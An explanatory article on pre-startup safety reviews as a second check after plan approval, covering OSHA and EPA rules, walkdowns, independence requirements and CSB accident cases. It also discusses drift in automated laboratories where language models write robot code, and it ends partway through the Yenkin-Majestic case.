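# Pre-startup safety reviews, dry runs and simulation as a second check before physical execution

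## Why an approved plan needs a second check before it runs

A pre-startup check is an inspection of a plant, machine or experiment after someone has approved the plan and before anything dangerous or costly begins. Chemical plants have the most formal version. Laboratories use looser ones, such as a rehearsal without the real materials, a trial with a very small quantity, or a software run with no equipment moving. All of these checks exist because reviewers approve a drawing or a written procedure, which other people or programs then turn into pipework or robot commands. The result may differ from what the reviewers approved.

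In the United States, the law requires the plant version at sites with highly hazardous chemicals as part of process safety management (PSM), a set of practices meant to prevent major releases, fires and explosions. The federal workplace-safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), created the requirement in a rule that took effect on 26 May 1992. OSHA (1992) said it issued the rule because workers were still being exposed to catastrophic releases. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the text of the rule, covers processes that involve a listed chemical above a threshold quantity and, with some exceptions, those that hold 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place.

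A plant uses management of change (MOC) to review and authorise a change before making it. After the construction work and before hazardous material enters, a pre-startup safety review (PSSR) checks that the new or changed plant matches its design and is ready to start up. MOC is an example of a first gate, which is the review that approves a plan or change before anyone builds or codes it. The PSSR is an example of a second gate, which is a separate check of the thing that is about to run, made after approval and before hazardous operation. Drift is any difference between what the reviewers approved at the first gate and what people or machines then build, load or carry out.

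### One change through a chemical plant

Suppose an engineer at a plant that stores ammonia proposes a new line between two tanks and fills in a change form. According to OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, a typical form gives the purpose of the change, its technical basis, the safety considerations, the procedures and drawings to update, the duration of a temporary change, and the approvals. A hazard review follows. For a minor and well-understood change, one authorised person with a checklist may be enough. For a complex change, OSHA suggests a formal hazard evaluation, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. In this case, the team notes that ammonia attacks brass, so every valve on the line must be steel. The drawings specify steel, and the managers sign the form.

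Reviewers approve a plan before anything is built, so even a perfect review can't show them which valves the storeroom will supply or whether the contractor will tighten the flange bolts evenly. In its guidance, OSHA asks employers to verify gaskets, packing, bolts, valves, lubricants and welding rods in the field, and to check the torque on bolts. Document reviewers can't check torque because the bolts haven't been tightened yet. If a fitter installs a brass valve where the drawing specifies steel, the approval covers a different line from the one in the plant.

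Some changes never reach the first check. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which it defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Without that exemption, every new gasket would need a review. But whoever picks the part must judge whether it qualifies, and a fitter who mistakes a brass valve for the equivalent of a steel one makes an unreviewed change without knowing it. The guidance gives a valve going from steel to brass as an example of a subtle change by a maintenance department that needs evaluation.

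Equipment can also change between approval and startup. A crew may add a bypass hose for a week of testing and then leave it in place. OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets and monitors a time limit. Its guidance also counts computer program revisions as changes, so an edit to the control software needs the same review as a new pipe. The same applies to altered alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block an action until a safe condition is met).

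Startup is the last chance to find the brass valve with little trouble. A team that checks the finished line against the drawing can read the marking on the valve body, which the people who signed the drawing could not do.

### One experiment through an automated laboratory

A liquid handler is a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between tubes and wells, the small hollows in a plastic plate. It pushes its pipette into a disposable plastic tip, draws up liquid, dispenses it elsewhere and discards the tip. Plates, tubes and racks of tips stand in fixed positions on its work surface, called the deck. A self-driving laboratory connects such machines to software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix, bake and scan powders past midnight with nobody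 in the room.

The instructions for these robots start life as a protocol, the ordered steps of an experiment, usually in ordinary prose. A person used to turn the prose into code. Language models now do much of this work, though laboratories differ in how much they hand over:

- Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a narrow job. The model designed the contents of plates with 384 wells each, 480 plates in six months, and robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks executed them using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written.
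- Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a longer chain. Language models collect a procedure from the web, write it out as structured English steps and translate those into robot commands. The commands then run in a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory that responds to the same commands, before the real robots receive them.
- In the work of Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *Self-Building Labs*, researchers set goals and approved plans, while AI agents built the digital twins, the device interfaces and the robot skills. Most of what lay between the approved plan and the moving arm was therefore the agents' work.

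A small experiment shows where execution can depart from the approved plan. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA through cycles of heating and cooling until there is enough of it to detect. Because PCR amplifies even tiny traces of DNA, contamination is a constant worry. Careful researchers therefore include a no-template control, a well that receives every ingredient except DNA. If that well gives a signal, DNA has got in, and the researcher cannot trust the other wells either.

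The written protocol tests whether a sample contains a certain gene. It uses eight wells that already hold the reaction mixture. The robot is to add the sample's DNA to seven of them, take a fresh pipette tip, and add water to the eighth, which is the control. A reviewer sees that the protocol is sound and approves it.

A person or a model then writes the code. One transfer command can do the whole job, with a list of eight sources, a list of eight destinations and a volume. The coder leaves out the tip setting. Opentrons' *Complex Command Parameters*, the manufacturer's documentation for a common make of liquid handler, lists five possible values for this setting. The default is "once", which means the robot picks up a tip at the start of the command, uses it for all the liquid handling and drops it at the end. So the tip that has just carried DNA into seven wells dips into the water and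 then into the control. The code is valid and the robot raises no error. Someone comparing the code with the protocol line by line may also miss the fault, because it lies in a setting that the code leaves out.

Experienced people make this mistake. In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) tested software that reads protocol code for faults. For comparison, they took eleven protocols they expected to be correct, mostly unaltered, from Opentrons' official tutorials and protocol library. Two contained a real tip-reuse bug.

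An approved plan needs a second check partly because a protocol is less detailed than the program that carries it out. In the system that Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, a single step that calls for four washes expands into 34 device commands, and a step that reads the plate's optical density expands into 12. Whoever approves the washing step approves its intention before the 34 commands are written. Protocols also leave out details that a human reader can supply, as when they specify only "room temperature". Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *LabCompiler* that researchers usually fill such gaps themselves, so two operators may carry out the same protocol differently.

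Even correct code can ruin an experiment if the deck is loaded incorrectly. In the Ginkgo experiments, people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and consumables. Mistakes in this work can go undetected because the code identifies each tube only by its position. If a technician swaps the water and the DNA, every command is still correct, but the control receives DNA instead of water.

When the robot runs, it may not do what the commands specify. The Opentrons OT-2, which Setty and colleagues call the most widely deployed open-source liquid handler in academic self-driving laboratories, is sold without a sensor to monitor whether liquid entered or left the tip. Machines that monitor this by pressure cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000.

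### Five faults

The ammonia line and the PCR plate can go wrong in the same five ways. One is a wrong plan, which is a failure of the first check, and the other four are drift.

| Fault | On the ammonia line | On the PCR plate | Drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | The reviewers approve brass valves | The approved protocol never asks for a fresh tip | No |
| Wrong translation | The construction drawing lists brass where the approved design has steel | The code leaves tip changes to the default | Yes |
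| Alteration after approval | A crew adds a bypass hose and leaves it in place | Someone edits the code to reuse tips because the rack is running low | Yes |
| Wrong setup | A fitter installs a brass valve on a line drawn with steel | The DNA tube stands where the water should be | Yes |
| Machine failure | A valve receives the signal to close and sticks open | The robot fails to pick up the fresh tip | Yes |

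A check that compares what is about to run with the plan will not catch an error in the plan, because the two agree. Li and colleagues point out that robot code can be valid and faithfully carry out an experiment that makes no scientific sense. To test their own system, they planted plausible errors in protocols, such as an incubation at 4°C instead of 37°C, or reagents for a different number of samples than an earlier step had prepared. They also collected natural errors from protocols that teams had written for iGEM, a synthetic biology competition.

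Choi and colleagues divide language models' translation errors into misreadings of the experiment (a missing step, a wrong order, a misunderstood condition) and commands that ignore how the machine works. They list tip-usage rules under the second type. The PCR default is hard to classify. The coder may have understood that the control needs a clean tip but not known what the machine does by default.

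Changing a plan after approval used to require a person to adjust the equipment or edit the protocol, but now it can happen during a run. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes AI agents that operate liquid handlers and other instruments, update parameters in real time and sometimes recover from hardware errors without intervention. This is useful when no one is in the laboratory, but the run may end with parameters that no reviewer saw. One possible answer is to approve limits instead of a fixed list of steps, so that a changed parameter counts as drift only if it falls outside them. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026), an agent chose its own measurements within limits that humans had set for the campaign, and the surrounding software authorised, validated and recorded any operation that changed the state of the laboratory.

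Some setup errors and machine failures are much easier to notice than others. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty supply of powder stops the work and sends an alert to a graduate student. Work continues if there is an air bubble in a pipette tip. Setty and colleagues list bubbles, missing tips and incomplete dispensing as failures that will not show up in the OT-2's execution log, which records only the commands the robot received and reported as done. A failure can also occur without anything breaking. Smith and colleagues' reactions generally incubated for 20 hours, but some stayed in the incubator for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. This delay counts as a machine failure in the broad sense that the equipment did not do what the design specified.

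Whether an error counts as a wrong plan or a wrong translation of the plan depends on which document was approved. Every plate that GPT-5 designed for Ginkgo had to pass an automatic check of its layout, reagents and volumes, but Smith and colleagues report that 2 of the 480 executed designs were still flawed. In one, the model had overridden a fixed buffer volume to make room for other ingredients, which pushed the total over the limit. In the other, GPT-5's code for converting nanolitres to microlitres divided by a million instead of a thousand, which left every well on the plate with only glucose and ribose. The conversion bug is a wrong translation of the recipe GPT-5 was trying to specify, but the design that passed the check already contained the error, so relative to that design it is a wrong plan. Comparing the robots' commands with the approved design would have found no difference.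 Two is a minimum, since it counts only the flaws that people noticed after the run. A plate that makes no protein is easy to notice, but a slightly wrong recipe would look like a mediocre result.

The same holds for the PCR plate. The reviewer approved an English protocol that requires a fresh tip, so the code's default departs from the approved plan, and a second check can compare the two. If the reviewer had approved the Python file instead, the missing tip change would have been part of the plan, and only a reviewer who knew the default could have caught it.

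## How a pre-startup safety review works

The federal requirement for a PSSR, about 110 words long, specifies when a plant must hold a review and what the review must confirm, but leaves the method to the employer. The teams, checklists, walkdowns and signatures are industry practices that developed around the requirement.

### The trigger and the four confirmations

OSHA's rule 29 CFR 1910.119(i) requires a PSSR for every new facility, and for a modified one when the change is "significant enough to require a change in the process safety information". Process safety information is the written file an employer must compile on a process before analysing its hazards. It covers the chemicals (toxicity, reactivity, the effects of mixing the wrong ones), the technology (the chemistry, the largest intended inventory, the safe limits for temperature, pressure and flow) and the equipment (materials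 of construction, piping diagrams, relief systems, interlocks). A change that makes any of this information wrong requires a PSSR. The new ammonia line needs one because it adds a pipe to the piping diagram.

Before a highly hazardous chemical enters the process, the review must confirm four things:

- The construction and equipment match the design specifications.
- Safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate.
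- At a new facility, a team has analysed the hazards of the process and the employer has resolved or implemented its recommendations. At a modified facility, the change has met the MOC requirements.
- Every employee involved in operating the process has completed training.

Only the construction item compares the plant with its design, so only that item can detect drift in the hardware. The management of change (MOC) item just confirms that the change went through the first check, the MOC review. A team could tick the MOC and training items without visiting the plant.

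The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar rule, 40 CFR 68.77, in its programme for preventing accidental chemical releases. In the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, the text is almost the same, with "stationary sources" in place of facilities and "regulated substances" in place of highly hazardous chemicals. One review can therefore satisfy both agencies. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes to revise 2024 amendments to the wider programme. The law firm Spencer Fane, in its August note *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule before the end of the year. The 2024 amendments changed the neighbouring sections on operating procedures and audits but not the one on pre-startup review.

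OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) explains why the rule requires reviews only for modifications "significant enough" to change the process safety information. The draft rule already tied reviews to that information, but a few commenters feared that it would require one for every minor modification. OSHA replied that it had never intended this and added the phrase to make that clear. Congress had used broader wording in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which told OSHA to require reviews of "all newly installed or modified equipment". Most physical alterations still require a review under OSHA's narrower wording, because they change the piping diagrams or the materials of construction, which are both part of the process safety information.

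Other commenters argued that a plant shouldn't have to carry out all the recommendations from its hazard analysis before starting up. OSHA agreed. The employer must address or resolve every recommendation, but may complete some after startup.

### What the trigger leaves out

A replacement in kind doesn't change the file, so it triggers neither management of change nor a pre-startup safety review. Elsewhere in the rule, OSHA requires employers to ensure that spare parts suit their use and to inspect equipment for proper installation. But it doesn't require anyone to collect the inspection results and review them as a whole before startup.

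Restart after maintenance is a larger gap. In a turnaround, which is a planned shutdown for inspection and repair, crews open vessels, unbolt flanges and insert blinds (solid plates that seal off a pipe while people work on it). If every part goes back where it was, the file stays correct and the law doesn't require a PSSR. But this legal test assumes that crews put everything back correctly, which is what a review would check. If they forget to remove a blind, the drawings still show the correct design, but the plant doesn't match them.

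OSHA requires a written procedure for starting up after a turnaround. In its nonmandatory guidance, it also advises employers to update the piping diagrams where necessary, consider refresher training, and revisit findings from incident investigations, audits and hazard analyses in case they affect the process about to start. An employer could do all of this without sending anyone to check whether a blind was left in the piping.

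OSHA covers operating procedures in a separate paragraph from process safety information, so a change to procedures may not require a PSSR. If an engineer changes the order in which operators open the valves on the ammonia line, MOC applies because it covers changes to procedures. A PSSR is required only if the new order also changes the process safety information, such as a safe pressure limit. The same rule applies to control software. A new interlock setting changes that information, but a new sequence of ordinary steps may not.

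California has stricter rules on who takes part. The state's Labor Code (Public.Law, *CA Lab Code Section 7863*) requires reviews to include "knowledgeable operating employees". For plants other than refineries, the California Department of Industrial Relations also requires employees with expertise in operations and engineering, and the employer must choose them for their experience with the systems under review. The team must confirm that both operators and maintenance workers have completed their training.

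The California Department of Industrial Relations' refinery rule also closes the turnaround gap by requiring a PSSR for all turnaround work and for partial or unplanned shutdowns. The team must confirm that maintenance and repair work, not just new construction, matches the design. It must include an operating employee who currently works in the unit as the employees' representative. The department's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* lists a comment period on proposed amendments that closed in January 2026, so these terms may change.

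Many companies voluntarily set a lower trigger. A common policy is to hold some form of PSSR after every MOC and every turnaround, with two people and a single page for a small job and a full team for a new unit.

### From choosing the team to signing for startup

A review of a new production unit might need a dozen people for several weeks, while a review of the ammonia line might need four people: an operator from the unit, the engineer who designed the line, an instrument technician and a mechanical inspector. Each notices different things. The operator sees that an emergency valve is three metres up with no platform, which the drawing can't show. The engineer knows why each valve is there, but is also the most likely to see the line as designed instead of as built, so it helps if someone else holds the drawing.

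The team leader adapts a standard checklist to the job and collects the approved documents. OSHA warns that hazard analysis checklists work well when a process is stable but may miss the most recent changes. A PSSR has the same weakness, because a checklist developed from ordinary pipe jobs has no item for whatever is unusual about the next one.

To detect drift, the team needs to compare the plant with the drawings that the reviewers approved at the first gate. During construction, contractors mark up the drawings to show what they installed, and drafters turn the mark-ups into "as-built" drawings. OSHA recommends that plants verify and keep these, since maintenance crews will need an accurate picture of the equipment for years. But if the fitter has installed a brass valve, an accurate as-built drawing will show a brass valve, and a team that compares the plant with that drawing will find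 no discrepancy. The team therefore has to treat every mark-up made after the approval as a difference that someone must explain.

The team then does a walkdown, a physical inspection that compares the equipment with the drawings. The drawing is usually a piping and instrument diagram, which shows every pipe, valve and instrument in order but not to scale. One person starts at the first tank, follows the pipe and colours in each symbol after finding the matching part. The team also checks the material stamped on the valve bodies and the arrow on each check valve (a valve that lets liquid flow only one way), and looks for blinds left in place.

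When the team reaches the second tank, any symbol still uncoloured represents a missing part. Extra parts are harder to find because the drawing doesn't show them, so the team also has to work from the pipe to the drawing, checking that each fitting has a symbol.

A walkdown can't show the inside of a weld, the gasket between two flanges or the pipe under its insulation. The team depends for these on records that inspectors made while the parts were still accessible, such as X-rays of welds and pressure-test certificates. If a record is wrong, the team will usually miss the fault.

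Alarms and interlocks need testing because a disconnected interlock looks the same as a working one. OSHA requires employers to inspect and test such controls, and to record the date, the tester's name, the equipment's serial number or other identifier, a description of the test and the result. In a thorough test, the technician applies pressure to the sensor and checks that the alarm sounds and the valve closes. Triggering the interlock from a control-room keyboard is quicker, but it leaves the sensor and its wiring untested. Testing can also leave the system set up differently from its design, because a technician may bypass one interlock to test another, and the bypass remains until somebody removes it.

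The team sorts the defects it finds into two lists, one to fix before startup and one to fix afterwards. This follows the distinction OSHA accepted in 1992 between resolving a recommendation and completing it. A reasonable test is whether the defect could cause a release, disable a safeguard or leave an operator without a needed instruction. A missing label on the emergency shut-off valve should therefore be fixed before startup, while unpainted steel can wait. Each item on the later list needs an owner and a deadline because there is much less pressure to finish it once the plant is running. A repair that departs from the approved design counts as a new change and needs its own MOC.

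Finally, a named manager signs, and the chemical can enter. The federal paragraph on PSSRs doesn't require a signature, but without one it's hard to tell who decided that the open defects were acceptable. A late project also has the most to gain from a quick answer at this point. Chemical Processing's *Perform A Proper Pre-Startup Safety Review* (2018), a trade article, describes a temptation to rush or skip the review when time and money are short.

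### A block valve below a relief valve

A relief valve protects a pressure vessel from bursting. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure reaches a set point, when it opens and releases the contents to a safe place. Maintenance crews must remove the valve for testing from time to time, which normally requires shutting down and emptying the vessel. An engineer proposes installing a manual shutoff valve, called a block valve, between the vessel and the relief valve. A crew could then close the block valve and remove the relief valve while the vessel stays in service.

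A closed block valve would leave the vessel with no relief, so the managers approve the change on condition that the block valve stays locked open during normal operation and that crews close it only under a written procedure with a second relief valve in service. The change alters the piping diagram and the relief system's design. OSHA counts both as process safety information, so the plant must hold a PSSR.

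Suppose a crew pressure-tests the vessel with water, at a pressure above the relief valve's set point. They close the block valve to keep the relief valve from opening, and forget to reopen it. A reviewer who ticks off parts against the diagram will find a block valve of the correct size and material in the correct place. The relief valve has a current test certificate, which is accurate because the relief valve works. The pressure alarm also passes its test. The team will find the fault only if someone checks the position of the handle and the lock against the words "locked open" on the diagram. If the checklist has a line for "valve installed" but none for "valve locked open", the team can complete every line and approve a vessel that has no pressure relief.

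Two other versions of the fault would need different items to expose them. In one, a crew adds the block valve for convenience without telling anyone. In the other, the managers approve the valve but the design includes no lock, so although the valve is open at startup, anyone can close it later.

| Item in the review | Approved valve left closed | Valve that nobody approved | Lock missing from the approved design |
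|---|---|---|---|
| Every part on the drawing is in the plant | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Every part in the plant is on the drawing | Passes | Exposes it | Passes |
| Valve positions and locks match the drawing | Exposes it | Passes, as the drawing has no entry for it | Passes |
| Change form is complete | Passes | Passes, as there is no form to examine | Passes |
| Relief valve has a current test certificate | Passes | Passes | Passes |
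| Procedures are adequate | Passes | Passes | May expose it |
| Training is complete | Passes | Passes | May expose it |

Without a change form, the plant has no prompt to hold a PSSR for the unapproved valve, so a team will find the valve only if it happens to be reviewing the same equipment for some other reason. OSHA's trigger for a PSSR depends on paperwork from the first check, so a change that skips that check tends to skip the PSSR too.

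The missing lock is an error in the plan, since the plant matches the drawing. A PSSR can still catch it, because OSHA requires procedures to be "adequate" as well as present, and reviewers have to judge whether they are. An operator who reads the procedure or attends the training may ask what stops someone on the night shift from closing the valve. This is a good practical argument for California's requirement that the review involve people who work in the unit.

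### Stricter reviews for safety systems and nuclear facilities

IEC 61511, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard, covers safety instrumented systems. These are the sensors, controllers and valves that automatically shut down a process when it leaves its safe range. The standard calls for functional safety assessments at several stages of a system's life, including one after installation and testing but before the hazard is present. The assessors compare the installed system with a safety requirements specification, which states what triggers each shutdown function, how fast it must act and how reliable it must be.

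Many of the assessors' questions are also part of a PSSR, such as whether procedures exist and staff are trained. The assessors also check whether engineers have validated the system, which means showing by inspection and test that it meets the specification, and whether any differences found have been resolved. The assessment is deeper than a PSSR but much narrower. Assessors could examine every shutdown function on the vessel and have no reason to look at the block valve, because neither it nor the spring-loaded relief valve is part of an instrumented system.

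The US Department of Energy uses operational readiness reviews at its own nuclear facilities, which include weapons plants and waste-treatment sites but not commercial power stations. Its Order 425.1D requires such a review for new facilities that are hazardous enough and for some restarts, such as those after the department has ordered a shutdown for safety reasons. OSHA's rule would not require a review for that kind of restart if the equipment stayed the same.

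The contractor that runs the facility first gets it ready and reviews it with its own team. The department then sends a second team. Besides inspecting equipment and records, the reviewers interview operators and watch them carry out procedures and emergency drills, which gives better evidence of competence than a training certificate. They separate findings that must be corrected before startup from those that can wait, much as a PSSR team does. Under the order, the review is meant to confirm that a facility is ready, and managers may not use it to find out what they still have to do. Many PSSRs serve both purposes, which is cheaper, but a team that arrives at a half-finished plant spends its time listing unfinished work.

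Rules differ on whether reviewers must be independent. The federal PSSR rule doesn't require it, so the engineer who designed the ammonia line may review it and the manager responsible for the start date may sign off. IEC 61511 requires the assessment team to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. The Department of Energy bars reviewers from judging work they are directly responsible for, and generally keeps people from the offices in charge of the work out of senior positions on the review team.

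Reviewers from outside the unit are more independent but know less about it. They may not realise that a particular valve sticks in cold weather, which an operator from the unit would know. But that operator may report to the manager who wants to start on Monday. A mixed team partly solves this problem, provided that the outsider has the authority to put a defect on the list for repair before startup.

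EPA's section on pre-startup review has no independence rules comparable to the strict ones it applies to some compliance audits, although the reviewers decide whether the chemical goes into the process. After certain accidental releases, according to the eCFR, a plant's next compliance audit must involve an outside auditor who gains nothing from the result beyond the fee. The auditor must also ensure that the outside staff on the audit accept no job at the plant for at least two years after submitting the report.

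## Accidents in which the pre-startup review failed

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) investigates chemical accidents in the United States and makes recommendations, but issues no citations or fines. Its reports are a good source on failed reviews because its investigators obtain the completed forms, interview the people who signed them and compare the answers with what they find in the wreckage. The table lists five of its cases, with pressures in pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure.

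| Accident | Approved state | State at startup | Pre-startup review | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP, Texas City, 2005 | Working level instruments and alarms | A level transmitter that misread and a failed backup alarm | Not held | Machine failure |
| Bayer, Institute, 2008 | A complete unit with active interlocks | A missing valve, a broken valve and bypassed interlocks | Held for both changes, with wrong answers | Wrong setup, machine failure and alteration after approval |
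| Williams, Geismar, 2013 | Shut-off valves with no lock and no extra relief valve | The same | Held before the safety approval, with key answers blank | Wrong plan |
| Yenkin-Majestic, Columbus, 2021 | A hatch able to hold 16 psi | A hatch that leaked at 9 psi | Completed, but nobody pressure-tested the hatch | Wrong translation |
| Dow, Plaquemine, 2023 | A clean, empty drum | Work lights inside the drum | Probably not required for this work; staff signed a closure form | Wrong setup |

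### BP Texas City: no review

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Crews had shut down part of a unit for a month of maintenance and were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower.

BP's own policy was stricter than the federal rule, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The federal rule probably didn't require a pre-startup safety review for this restart, but BP required one after every turnaround. A technical team had to check the procedures, training, alarms and instrument calibration, and senior managers had to sign before startup. Nobody held the review, because the process safety coordinator for that part of the refinery didn't know the policy covered this job. The policy document was still marked "For Comment", although the refinery had been using it for two years.

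Before the startup, operators had reported that the transmitter measuring the liquid level in the tower was inaccurate, and that the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to use. Supervisors decided there wasn't enough time in the schedule to repair the transmitter and planned to do it after startup. Operators had also twice found that a pressure control valve didn't move. They told a frontline supervisor, who didn't write a work order and later signed that all the control valves had passed their tests.

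The signed startup procedure had its own list of checks and could have served as a second safeguard. Technicians had begun testing the critical alarms the day before the explosion when a supervisor told them there was no time for more. The supervisor then initialled the tests as complete. A trainee, on a supervisor's instructions, initialled the steps for adequate staffing and for correcting unsafe conditions.

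During the startup, the operators overfilled the tower. The backup alarm should have sounded at 2.4 metres but did not. Shortly after one o'clock, the liquid had reached 48 metres, while the transmitter showed 2.4 metres and falling. The liquid spilled over the top, passed through the relief valves and came out of a stack open to the air, and the vapour ignited.

The instruments no longer worked as designed, so the main fault was machine failure. The operators also departed from the written startup procedure by filling the tower too high and keeping its outlet valve closed. This was partly habit, since most of the 19 startups in the previous five years had deviated from the procedure in some way. To discover this, a team would have had to ask operators what they actually did as well as read the procedure.

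The design itself had a weakness that even a thorough comparison against it would not have caught. The transmitter covered only a short span within the bottom 2.7 metres of the tower, so an accurate one would have read "full" whether the liquid was at 3 metres or 48.

The investigators say that a PSSR team would have verified all the unit's safety systems. That would have required an honest review, and people who initialled untested alarms might have ticked the boxes on another form too. But the PSSR also required signatures from managers above the people rushing the startup, and confirmation that all non-essential people had left the unit and the neighbouring ones. Three contractor crews were still working inside the unit, and contractors' trailers stood next to it. Moving the crews and the people in the trailers away would have reduced the harm even if every instrument had stayed broken.

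### Bayer CropScience: wrong answers on the checklist

On 28 August 2008, a vessel called the residue treater exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two employees. The plant used it to break down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. The reaction gives off heat. If operators first fill part of the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to about 135°C, the methomyl breaks down as it arrives. In a cold vessel, it builds up and can react all at once. Interlocks were meant to keep the feed valve shut until the solvent was hot and circulating.

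That summer Bayer had replaced both the vessel and the unit's control system. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's full report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), shows that staff held a PSSR for each change but did both badly. The board's short digest, *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns*, says that staff did not apply the standard PSSR practices to the control system project. That is accurate only if it means that the review fell below the usual standard.

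For the vessel, the team filled in an eight-page checklist of yes-or-no questions. They answered "yes" when asked if adequate operating procedures existed, though the operators were working from an unapproved draft that didn't explain the new control system. For the control system, they marked equipment checks as complete although one valve was missing from a solvent line and another had a broken stem. They did acknowledge that nobody had arranged adequate technical support for the startup, and they named two people to fix this. But they set no deadline, and the startup went ahead without enough support.

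The two valve faults upset the balance of solvents upstream, so methomyl that should have crystallized stayed dissolved and flowed on towards the residue treater. The liquid fed to the treater contained as much as 40% methomyl, compared with about 22% normally. Staff had also skipped a solvent-only run that would have tested the instruments and warmed the vessel. Operators then bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed.

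A walkdown with functional tests could have found both the missing valve, which was a wrong setup, and the broken stem, which was a machine failure. The operators bypassed the interlock after approval, so an earlier inspection could not have found that alteration. But some operators had been bypassing this interlock for a long time, because the heater could not easily bring the solvent up to the required temperature. The team that analysed the unit's hazards apparently didn't know this and assumed the interlock would work. Operators also had no direct part in the PSSR. Asking an operator how startups normally went might have revealed both the weak heater and the habit of bypassing the interlock.

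The software may also have differed from its design. The investigators first say that bypassing a safety interlock required a password that the control-room operators didn't have. In their analysis of the accident, however, they say that a lack of password control let staff bypass the interlocks. If both statements are correct, the running system lacked a protection that its design included. A reviewer could have tested this in a few minutes by trying to bypass an interlock from an operator's workstation.

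### Williams Geismar: a faithful copy of a bad plan

At the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, two reboilers heated a distillation column. In each one, hot water flowed through tubes surrounded by liquid propane. The original design had no valves between the reboilers and the column, so a relief valve on top of the column protected all three vessels. But residue from the water clogged the tubes, and cleaning them meant stopping the column. In 2001, Williams added valves so that one reboiler could run while the other was shut off and cleaned. Closing a reboiler's valves also cut it off from the relief valve.

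The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016) shows that Williams held its reviews in the wrong order. Managers had approved $270,000 for the project in 2000. Reviewers completed the pre-startup safety review (PSSR) on 1 February 2001, during a shutdown that ended later that month. Williams didn't begin the management of change (MOC) review until 2 March and approved it on 6 April. The PSSR team therefore had no approved safety review to compare the plant with.

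Managers approved the PSSR form even though reviewers had left several of its 21 questions blank. The unanswered questions included whether anyone had completed a hazard analysis, whether operators had been trained, and whether the path to the relief valves was open, with any block valves sealed open. Reviewers answered "yes" to whether procedures were in place, but the only applicable procedure was a generic one from 1996, written for reboilers with the process liquid inside the tubes rather than outside them, as it was here.

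The plant matched its drawings, but the design was dangerous because nobody had specified a lock or a separate relief valve for the idle reboiler. Checking every valve against the drawings would therefore not have helped.

The question about relief valves, which was left blank, could have exposed the danger because a reviewer could answer it correctly even if the design was wrong. The reviewer only had to trace the pipe from the idle reboiler towards the relief valve and notice the closed valve in between. The same issue came up in the management of change (MOC) review, where reviewers answered that the valves did not need to be sealed open.

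In 2006, a hazard analysis team noticed that the reboilers might lack pressure relief and recommended locking open at least one valve on each. The contractor leading the analysis wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. Williams sealed open a valve only on the reboiler in use, then recorded the recommendation as complete in January 2010. It did not conduct a management of change review or a pre-startup safety review for the seals. In this case, comparing the recommendation with the installed equipment would have revealed the error, because the recommendation covered both reboilers and only one had a seal.

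In 2011, the next hazard analysis team relied on the record that both reboilers had seals and asked for them to be added to the drawing. The employee who kept the engineering records checked the plant's list of seals, which covered only the reboiler in service, and in 2012 added a note to the drawing saying that only that reboiler had them. The drawing then matched the plant, so comparing the two would no longer reveal that seals were missing, just as comparing the ammonia line with an as-built drawing would not reveal that a brass valve was the wrong choice.

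By 13 June 2013, one of the reboilers had been idle for 16 months. Staff thought it contained nitrogen, but liquid propane had got in, perhaps through a leaking valve or one opened by mistake. That day, a supervisor looking into a drop in water flow probably opened the hot water valves. The trapped propane heated up and expanded, and the reboiler burst about three minutes later. Two workers died and 167 people reported injuries.

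### Yenkin-Majestic: a hatch tested below its required pressure

Yenkin-Majestic made resin in heated vessels called kettles at its plant in Columbus, Ohio. In 2020, an automation project blocked one kettle's manway, the hatch through which workers entered it. The company hired contractors to build a new manway and told them that the highest pressure would be 16 psi. The original was rated to 50 psi.

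OSHA's rule covered the kettle, and it required a pre-startup safety review because the new opening changed the equipment information on file. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Vessel Leak, Vapor Cloud Explosion, and Fire at Yenkin-Majestic Resin Plant* (2023), the company completed the review and the management-of-change form as its own procedures required. But the investigators found no calculations showing that the lid, flange and gasket together could withstand 16 psi, and nobody had tested the assembly at that pressure. The company had specified a strong enough hatch, but the contractors' version was weaker.

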